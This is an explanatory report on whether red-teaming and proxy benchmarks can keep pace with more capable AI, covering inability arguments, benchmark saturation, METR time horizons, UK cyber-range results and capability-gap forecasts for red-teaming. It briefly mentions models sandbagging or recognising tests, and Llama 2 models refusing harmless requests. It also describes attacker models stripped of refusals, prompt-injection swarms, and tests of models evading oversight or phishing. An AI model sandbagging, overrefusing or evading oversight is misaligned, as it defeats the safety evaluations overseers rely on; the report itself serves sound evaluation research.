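# Can Red-Teaming and Benchmarks Keep Up with More Capable AI?

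## What are red-teaming and proxy benchmarks, and what are they meant to show?

Red-teaming and benchmarks are the two main methods AI developers and governments use to judge how dangerous an AI model is. Most of these models are large language models, programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, when connected to tools, carry out work over many steps. Developers cannot tell what a model will be able to do by inspecting the program, so they test it, often shortly before deciding whether to release it.

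In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and search for a model's failures. The practice comes from computer security and, before that, from military exercises in which a "red team" played the enemy. The testers can be people (human red-teaming) or another AI system (automated red-teaming). A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks. A proxy benchmark is one whose results stand in for a real-world danger that nobody tests directly, usually because a direct test, such as letting a model help release a pathogen, would be a crime or a disaster.

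### Early examples

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) described a large early human red-teaming exercise at the AI company Anthropic. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and asked them to get a chat assistant to say harmful things. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, then at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The workers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Some of the models had almost no safety treatment, while others were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies of the kind people prefer. On an automatic score of harmlessness, the models trained with human feedback became harder to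 attack as they grew, while the rest showed no such trend. The workers' own ratings showed no clear effect of size.

The researchers acknowledged several gaps. No worker asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on Python programs. In its own informal attempts, the team asked the assistant to play a malevolent character and it did, but the dataset contained no attacks of this type. When a worker asked for instructions to build a bomb, the team did not know whether that worker could tell if the answer would work. Even on ordinary transcripts, people disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. Agreement between the attacker and three later reviewers was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement.

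Automated red-teaming appeared at about the same time. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, also from 2022, used a language model in place of human attackers. According to Ganguli and colleagues, the attacking model found groups of people that the target discussed offensively and got the target to leak private training data.

The usual measure for both kinds of red-teaming is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which at least one attack makes the model fail. Some papers, including *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026), instead divide the number of responses in which the model fails by the total number of attempts. If a tester makes ten attempts on each of ten forbidden requests and succeeds once on each, the first method gives 100% and the second 10%.

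LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks from July 2024, is an example of a proxy benchmark. OpenAI used it to gauge biological ability, one precursor of being able to help with a biological weapon. In one part, the model has to correct errors in the instructions for a laboratory experiment. According to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on this part by September 2024, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. The experts' score is the human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same task, and it helps readers interpret the model's score. Some benchmarks instead make the comparison in hours, using a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in expert working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

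### Can it, would it, and do the safeguards hold?

Either method can serve different purposes. A capability test measures what a model can do at its best, whether or not it would do so for a member of the public. A propensity test measures what the model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it lies to a user or oversteps its instructions to finish a task. A safeguard test checks whether refusals, filters and monitoring hold up against somebody determined to get past them. The safety report for Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) covers all three separately, with capability assessments for each type of risk, an alignment assessment of the model's behaviour, and a chapter on how well the safeguards against misuse resist attack.

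A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still be able to do so, so a refusal is no evidence about capability. A model's propensities can also make a capability test unreliable. The model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), and it may deliberately underperform (sandbagging).

Ganguli's crowdworkers were mostly testing safeguards. By 2023, attention had moved to capability. On 17 March 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, published an update on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. ARC wanted to know whether the models could gain resources and evade human oversight by themselves. With researchers supervising every risky step, the models had some success at browsing the internet, getting people to do things for them and making long-term plans, but they could not reliably combine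 these skills. ARC concluded that the models were not capable of the dangerous activities, but in the same update it called its testing insufficient for many reasons.

In a fuller study, the same team built and tested four agents, each made of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and lets it work in many steps. One task was to get a named person's Harvard password through a phishing email, with a student volunteer playing the victim. The agents drafted emails and partly built a fake website. The team meant failure to be informative, so it picked tasks such that an agent unable to do almost all of them would be unlikely to survive and spread on its own.

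### The inability argument

This reasoning, that a model is safe to release because tests show it cannot do the dangerous thing, is called the inability argument. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (November 2024) reported that developers were relying primarily on this argument at the time. Others already expected it to stop holding as models improved.

The argument begins with a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm, by which steps and with which means. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) works through a computer security example in which a person without technical expertise uses an AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The analyst identifies a skill that the harm requires, here finding and exploiting software flaws, and then chooses a proxy for it. One such proxy is a set of "capture the flag" exercises,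 in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of text. The analyst then tests the model on the proxy and rules the threat out if the model cannot raise the amateur's results to the level of a more dangerous class of attacker.

The argument has two premises, that the harm requires skill *C* and that any model with *C* would pass test *P*. If the model fails *P*, it lacks *C* and so cannot cause the harm. When a harm requires several skills together, it is enough to show that the model lacks one of them. Google DeepMind argued this way that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. As *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reconstructs the case, such harm would require both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness (knowledge of the model's own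 circumstances), so DeepMind needed to show only that one of the two was missing. The advantage of this approach is that DeepMind did not have to prove anything about the model's goals.

A low score supports the conclusion only under certain conditions, and they are demanding.

1. **The proxy must be necessary for the harm.** If an attacker could succeed without the tested skill, by buying a ready-made tool or taking another route, failing the test rules out nothing. The same goes for a test that is harder than the crime.
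2. **The testers must have pushed the model to its limit.** This work is elicitation: getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, computing budget, repeated attempts or further training. The team behind the phishing test conceded that better agents than theirs were almost certainly possible, since they had sampled each model's answer only once.
3. **The test must be hard enough.** On an easy test, harmless and dangerous models alike score near the top, and there is no low score to argue from. A benchmark in that state, which no longer separates the best models or bounds their ability, has reached saturation.

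*Safety Cases* (2024) adds two more assumptions. The model must stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or its makers modify it. The red team must also be about as good at thinking up ways to cause harm as the eventual users and the AI systems themselves.

These conditions strongly affect how much a test result should change the estimated risk. In an invented example, 20 of 100 models are dangerous. On a good test, 19 of the dangerous models and 40 of the 80 harmless ones pass. Only 1 of the 41 models that fail is dangerous, so a low score cuts the risk from 20% to about 2%. If the testers do a poor job of eliciting the models' capabilities, and 8 dangerous models and 56 harmless ones fail, a model that fails still has a one-in-eight chance of being dangerous. If the test is so easy that all 20 dangerous models and 76 of the harmless ones pass, a pass only raises the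 estimate from 20% to about 21%.

The same arithmetic shows why a high score does not by itself prove danger. Of the 59 models that pass the good test, only 19, about a third, are dangerous. The test measures a skill that the harm requires, but that skill is seldom enough to cause the harm. Someone who can correct a laboratory protocol on paper still has to obtain materials, handle them, and notice what went wrong when the culture dies. When a model passes, the developer loses one reason for thinking it safe and needs another. One way to look for another is an uplift trial, which compares people working with a given AI system to people working without it or with a different one.

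### Capability thresholds

Companies have written this reasoning into their safety policies. Most large developers publish one, and most of these policies contain capability thresholds, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards.

For example, under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026), the company first identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, such as through cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It then defines a "Critical Capability Level" as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause harm in one of these ways. Before the first public release of a new frontier model, Google runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close the model is to that level. It also sets alert thresholds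 below the critical level to leave a margin until the next full assessment.

When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google examines it more closely and prepares a response plan. The plan usually includes security to stop outsiders from stealing the model, and deployment safeguards such as training it to refuse and monitoring its use. But if the model still looks far from the critical level, Google may raise the alert threshold instead. For a model that has reached the critical level, the assessment also draws on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. For a model that has reached no threshold, Google explicitly makes the inability argument that the risk is acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to severe harm. Google also admits that its assessments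 will often be partly subjective.

The wording of a threshold determines what the tests have to rule out. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model counts as "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached "Critical", the level above "High", in computer security. Three weeks later it concluded that Astra had reached that level. By then it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

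Anthropic has moved towards looser commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy, from 2023, tied each capability level to required safeguards and promised a pause if those safeguards were not in place in time. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still lists thresholds, but says that the company cannot specify in much detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one. GovAI reports that such frameworks have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

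### What it means for a test to scale

A testing method scales if it keeps producing valid conclusions affordably and on time as models improve. Validity can fail if the capability gap, the difference in general ability between an attacker and the model it attacks, comes to favor the model. It can also fail if threat coverage, the share of the ways a model could cause harm that the tests examine, shrinks as the model becomes able to do more. Early on, when the task was only to make a chatbot say something bad, Ganguli and colleagues already called crowdworker red-teaming expensive and possibly slow to do at scale.

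Whether an evaluation is timely depends on how often new models are released. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed evaluations that could keep up, along with occasional slower, deeper studies to check that the quick ones still worked. The quick tests are then only as trustworthy as the latest deep study, which may be weak evidence about the next model.

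## What happens when models reach the top of a benchmark?

Benchmark scores rank models, and a low score indicates an upper limit on what a model can do. Once models reach the top of a benchmark, their scores no longer do either. Losing the upper limit is much worse for safety than losing the ranking, because the inability argument (that a model is safe because it can't do serious harm) depends on that limit.

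### How common is saturation?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) looks for saturation in 60 text benchmarks, taken mainly from developers' reports and highly cited papers. It counts a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. The definition doesn't include human performance, because models can pass the human baseline and still differ from each other.

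To measure saturation, the researchers took the five best scores on each benchmark. They compared the gap between first and fifth place, Δ, with its standard error, SE, which is roughly the gap that chance alone would produce. The saturation index is then

*S* = exp(−(Δ / SE)²)

The index is near 1 when chance could easily explain the gap between the top models' scores and near 0 when the models clearly differ. Suppose the best model gets 92% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best gets 88%. The index is 0.84, and the researchers consider 0.7 or above high. On a 10,000-question test, the same scores give an index of 0.41, because scores on a longer test are more precise.

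By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, 14 of them with an index of 0.9 or more. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That difference is not statistically significant by itself, but when the researchers put all the factors into one model, age and the number of test questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

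Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, and a few of them, such as ARC-AGI, remain unsaturated despite long exposure. Developers often keep benchmark questions secret so that models cannot learn the answers in training, but benchmarks with hidden questions were about as saturated as public ones. Only four of the 60 had hidden questions, though, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice also made no clear difference, and those two groups were similar in size (31 and 28). Benchmarks that cover several languages looked more durable, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

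The figure of 29 depends a good deal on the researchers' settings. When they used the top three models instead of the top five, the order of the benchmarks barely changed, but fewer than half stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The finding that large tests resist saturation is also partly built into the formula, because adding questions lowers the index even if no model's score changes, as the example above shows.

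A more serious problem for safety purposes is that the index uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so it is also high when five models are stuck at 30%. Akhtar and colleagues call that stagnation and admit that it is hard to tell apart from saturation in practice. A developer could still cite a score of 30% as evidence that a model lacks a skill. Conversely, scores of 99% and 95% on a 10,000-question test give an index of only 0.06, although there is almost no room left at the top. So "nearly half" is an estimate of how many benchmarks no longer rank the best models. The number that no longer put an upper bound on a model's abilities could be higher or lower.

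### Measuring ability in hours of human work

A scale with no maximum would seem to avoid the problem. The best-known attempt is METR's time horizon, which converts scores into hours of human work, a unit with no 100% mark. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the three-step method.

1. **Time the humans.** METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people need 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as a 2-hour task.
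2. **Run the model.** The model works in a scaffold, with about the same instructions and tools as the people had. It tries each task six times, and reviewers check for runs in which it cheated.
3. **Fit a curve.** METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

One way to write the curve is *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 hours and, for simplicity, β is 1, a model has an 80% chance of success on a 1-hour task, 50% on a 4-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

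A 4-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time, on average, across tasks that take people four hours. The model usually finishes much faster than people do, and its success rate varies from task to task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also more clearly specified than most jobs, with full instructions and a success criterion that a computer can check. The people METR timed had no more background knowledge of the project than a new hire would.

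### Running out of long tasks

Although the scale has no maximum, the available tasks limit how high it can measure. A curve can locate the point where a model succeeds half the time only if the model fails a fair number of tasks, and by early 2026 the best models failed few of them.

METR had tried to prevent this by adding longer tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The extra tasks helped at first. The top of the confidence interval for the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But the interval was wide again for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put its horizon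 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and attributed the width to a nearly saturated benchmark. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and within weeks thought this much too low.

| Model | Estimated 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 3.3 |
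| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 12.5 |

The first four rows come from METR and the last from Cotra.

A small calculation shows why the upper end becomes unreliable first. Suppose a suite has five tasks of 16 hours each, and a model completes four of them. On the curve above, a model with a 64-hour horizon has an 80% chance on each task, so it would be expected to complete four. But a model with a 16-hour horizon, which has a 50% chance on each, would complete at least four about 19% of the time. Five tasks are too few to tell these models apart, even though one has four times the horizon of the other. A hundred such tasks would be enough, since the expected results would be 80 and 50 successes. Running the same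 five tasks repeatedly would help much less, because a model often succeeds on a given task every time or never, as GPT-5's results show. If the model completed all five, the data would not rule out a horizon of a thousand hours.

In its progress report for February, METR (2026) called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated, within weeks of the suite's release. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. For a safety decision, that notice matters more than any single estimate, because above 16 hours the suite could still show that a model was very capable but could no longer rule out that it could do longer tasks.

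Replacing tasks also changes the measurements of old models. On the new suite, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. If a safety policy had set its threshold at, say, three hours, GPT-5 would have been below it on the old tasks (2 hours 18 minutes) and above it on the new ones (3 hours 34 minutes).

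### A longer suite, and tenfold growth a year

METR responded on 20 November 2026 with a new version of the chart, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The suite now has tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks that no program can score.

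On the tasks with checkable answers, the exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase each year. If the trend lasts, models a year from now will be able to finish tasks that take a person about ten weeks, and models a year later will be able to finish tasks that take about two years.

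The results on judgment were worse. In one task, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. They also failed to design evaluations that METR's staff considered useful, although the best came close. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that the more creative tests were a welcome change and that the models' weakness on open-ended work was no surprise (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

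These results show where models still have room to improve, but also why METR expects more trouble. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, since few people will spend weeks on a timed task. The suite has too few judgment tasks for METR to say how fast models are improving on them. People also have to score each answer, which takes time and leads to disagreements. METR's Matt Putz called such tasks "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The new suite has therefore raised the ceiling partly by relying on less certain human times and on tasks that are harder to score.

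### How much do the hours mean?

Two statistical studies from late 2026 tested how reliable the time horizon is. They used different approaches but similarly concluded that trends are more reliable than individual numbers.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questioned the assumption that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve and found that it is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes people 30 minutes is hardly harder for a model than one that takes them 3. Beyond 30 minutes the curve rises almost steadily, which means that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

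This makes the early part of the trend weaker evidence of progress, since models could have crossed the flat stretch with little real improvement. Recent growth is less affected, because today's best models are well past 30 minutes. Predictions also call for caution, since nobody has enough data to say whether the curve has another flat stretch at, say, 100 hours. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI has units of equal size, so a small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a very large gain in ability, or the reverse.

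On 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, looked at the human side of the scale. METR had used the average successful human time for each task as if it were exact. It had ignored the people who gave up or failed, and had filled in a guess where nobody had succeeded. When ErnestScribbler allowed for these uncertainties, the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves moved much more:

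- Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because a task that defeats some people is harder than the times of the successful ones suggest.
- A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Other errors have the opposite effect. Some tasks labelled as very long are really shorter, so solving them makes a strong model's horizon look longer than it is. In a March analysis, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

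The trend holds up better because if every human time is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is wrong by that factor too, and the ratio between any two models stays the same. An error factor that grows with task length would change that ratio. For instance, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, which would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. A reliable doubling time is valuable for forecasting, but it is not much help in deciding whether to release a model, because an inability argument depends on that model's current horizon.

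Test tasks also differ from ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes and 9 minutes, which puts the extrapolations at roughly nine and six hours. Naam used estimates that other analysts had derived from models' scores on a different index, rather than METR's direct measurements, so part of the gap may come from that step. But the direction of the gap agrees with METR's own warning that its tasks are cleaner than real ones.

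If benchmark horizons overstate what models can do at work, they may also overstate the safety risk, depending on the threat. Writing a research plan is messy, and people disagree about whether the result is any good. Breaking into a computer network has a clear goal, and the attacker can tell at once whether it has worked. In that respect, it is closer to METR's test tasks than most office work is.

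### The UK's simulated networks

Computer security is also where a government's hardest test has failed fastest. The AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the UK government, builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges and records whether a model can take one over without human help. A range is a better proxy for a real attack than a set of separate puzzles because the model has to combine many skills over a long sequence of steps.

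"The Last Ones" tests whether a model can complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended corporate network. No model did so until April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of its ten runs. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10, and that it also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10. The article gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 3 out of 10 on "The Last Ones", while gentic.news gives it 2 out of 10. With so few attempts, these differences mean little. Even a gap as large as 3 versus 6 would occur by chance more than a third of the time between two equally capable models.

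The Institute then built a much harder test, "Zero Energy", which imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months on it and worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's computer security agency. They followed good security practice throughout. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), specialists reviewed the design and nobody planted a way in. Unlike the designers of a puzzle with a known solution, the builders did not know whether any attack would work, so the model had to find weaknesses they had missed.

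On 1 December 2026 the Institute announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and a fault in the testing infrastructure stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

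Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that made the task easier than a real attack: the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. Turning off the safeguards is right for a capability test, but the other two conditions limit the conclusion. A real company might have noticed the intruder and cut it off, and a model without the extra access might have needed longer or failed. Thesis9 is right that the result does not show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company.

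However, none of these conditions restores the upper limit. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 78% to 100%, and results on the range don't show how the model would do on a harder network. Success rates no longer separate the two Astra models either. The Institute can still compare models by how long they take and what they cost, which is worth doing because an attack that costs $5 is a bigger problem than one that costs $500. But time and cost on a network that a model always beats measure efficiency, so they cannot support a claim that the model is unable to do something.

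The range had separated one generation of models from the next only once. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the Institute had expected it to hold "for a lot longer". Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

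*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the private company Irregular, shows that relying on one set of hard targets can be misleading. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's individual challenges in both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored only 52% on evading detection, about the same as its predecessor. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The Institute's network was also hardened, and the same model beat it in every completed run. Both results can be correct because the targets were different, but it would have been wrong to treat Irregular's finding as a general limit on GPT-6 Astra.

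### Can testers keep building harder tests?

In one sense, tests can keep up with models, because evaluators can make them harder. METR added week-long tasks when the old ones became too easy, and the Institute can build a network with stronger defenses, including active defenders. Akhtar and colleagues recommend planning for saturation from the start by writing larger and harder question sets, replacing questions regularly, and setting a rule for when to retire a benchmark. They also point out that saturation can be good news if it means that models have really mastered a useful task.

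Updating a benchmark with new material can make it hard again. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original version of ExploitBench, a security benchmark, but 39% on a version rebuilt with software vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, in which case the 100% overstated its skill at finding new ones, or the recent flaws may be harder. Either way, the new version can still measure improvement. New vulnerabilities appear all the time, so security testers will not run out of material, but they will have to rebuild the benchmark again as the current ones become old.

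If horizons double every 3.6 months, a suite that can measure horizons up to *k* times as long as today's best will last about 3.6 × log₂(*k*) months, so doubling the length of its longest tasks adds only 3.6 months. If the best models now manage about 40 hours, a suite needs enough tasks of around 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work, to give reliable estimates for a year. To last two years, it needs tasks of about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work. The people providing the human baseline would finish just as the suite became unable to measure the best models. Such baselines are expensive, but at that length the time they take is an even bigger obstacle.

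The time it takes to build a benchmark also matters. If the same trend applies to attacks on networks, the length of task that models can handle grows by a factor of 2.6 in the five months it took to build Zero Energy. Designers therefore have to aim well beyond the models they can test during that time, and guess how far. If they aim too high, every model will fail the test, and the results won't show that models are approaching the dangerous level.

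The trend may slow down, and a test does not need to last for years to be useful. Developers who release a model every few months need a valid limit for that model only until the next one arrives, so a steady supply of short-lived tests could be enough, much as vaccine makers update the flu vaccine every year. This is reasonable in fields like software security, where new problems are plentiful and a computer can check the answers. The argument is weaker where each new task needs months of expert work, and it fails if a model saturates the test on its first try, as happened with Zero Energy. The Institute then had no low score for the new models and no harder range ready to replace Zero Energy.

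Evaluators can also find headroom by testing models on messy, real work, where they still do badly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Such tests could stay unsaturated for longer than tests with checkable answers. But poor results support an inability argument only if the harm requires the tested skill. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the six models, still took over Zero Energy 12 times out of 12.

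## Can people still find the failures of a model more capable than they are?

Red-teaming has no fixed list of tasks, so models cannot saturate it the way they saturate a benchmark. Its results depend on the testers. If a model is better at seeing through tricks than its testers are at inventing them, they will find fewer of its failures, though it may still have many. Developers and government institutes have human experts attack new models, so it matters how wide the capability gap can get before those experts stop being useful.

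### A formula for the capability gap

Studying this directly would require human testers of many ability levels working under the same conditions. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models as the testers instead. They took 22 openly available models, from very weak to fairly strong, and retrained them to stop refusing, because a model with its safety training intact usually won't help attack another one. These attacker models used four published methods that imitate how people try to talk a model into misbehaving. The 29 targets included leading closed models of the time from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the study tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target.

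Each attacker worked through 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. It had about 25 tries at each request with each method, and the request counted as a success if any try worked. For each pair, the researchers kept the result of the best method. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law.

Stronger models were better attackers, and their average success rate rose roughly linearly with their exam score. They were also harder targets. Success fell gradually as a target approached the strongest attacker's level, then quickly once the target was ahead. Attack success correlated more strongly with scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion. That is plausible, but the correlations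 were high for nearly every subject, and a multiple-choice exam does not measure persuasion.

The later paper *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) takes as given the first finding, that more capable models attack better, and examines why. For instance, agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon moved to promising approaches sooner than weaker attackers and were better at wording attacks so that they did not look suspicious.

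The second finding can be written as a formula:

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

Here logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds. The logit stretches the scale near the top, so a rise from 89% to 99% on the exam counts almost five times as much as a rise from 20% to 30%. The researchers got the two constants by fitting a line for each target across all its attackers and taking the median line. They left out a few early Llama models that fitted badly. The slope of 1.73 means that when a target's odds of answering an exam question correctly double, the attacker's odds of success fall by a factor of about 3.3.

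Panfilov and colleagues then made a forecast for human testers, assuming that a person would score 0.898 on MMLU-Pro (a logit of 2.18) and that this score would stay fixed while the targets improved. A target that scores 0.95 has a logit of 2.94, so the gap is −0.77. Multiplying the gap by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives a logit of −2.12, which converts to a forecast of 10.7%.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Gap | Forecast success rate for the human |
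|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 64% |
| 0.898 (an equal) | 0 | 31% |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% |
| 0.99 | −2.42 | 0.7% |

With 50 requests, this tester would succeed on about 16 against an equally capable target and about 5 against the target at 0.95. Against the target at 0.99, the tester would have about a 70% chance of finding no failures, if the requests are independent.

### How far to trust the forecast

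The human attacker in this forecast is far more capable than the strongest attacker in the study, which scored 0.62, so the forecast works only if the capability gap between attacker and target is all that matters. The formula gives the same result for a person at 0.898 attacking a target at 0.95 as for a model at 0.62 attacking a target at 0.78, and nobody has checked that these cases are equivalent.

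The researchers also assumed the score of 0.898 without testing anyone, and the forecast is sensitive to it. Against the target at 0.95, a person who scored 0.85 would succeed about 5% of the time, and one who scored 0.95 would succeed 31% of the time. An exam score also may not be the right measure for a person. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework might miss a weak model specially trained to attack, and a professional red-teamer is likewise a specialist in attacking.

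MMLU-Pro also has the problem described in the last section. Near the top of its scale, a four-point difference in score changes the forecast from 11% to under 1%. If even two or three questions in a hundred had a wrong or ambiguous answer key, a score of 0.99 would be a poor measure of ability, and the forecast for the most capable models would depend on noise.

Four early Llama models from Meta were exceptions to the trend, resisting attack much better than their exam scores suggested, even when the attacker was far more capable. The researchers guess that the three Llama 2 models refused too many requests, even harmless ones, and that Meta had trained the small Llama 3 model against attacks. Later Llama models followed the trend again. A developer can therefore make a model hard to break without making it smarter, and the formula doesn't account for that effort.

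The curve also depends on the attack method and the choice of requests. Better methods let an attacker succeed across a wider gap. When the researchers switched to a second set of requests, about catastrophic harms, every attacker did better than on HarmBench, although the curve kept the same general shape. I therefore expect the direction of the forecast to be more reliable than its percentages.

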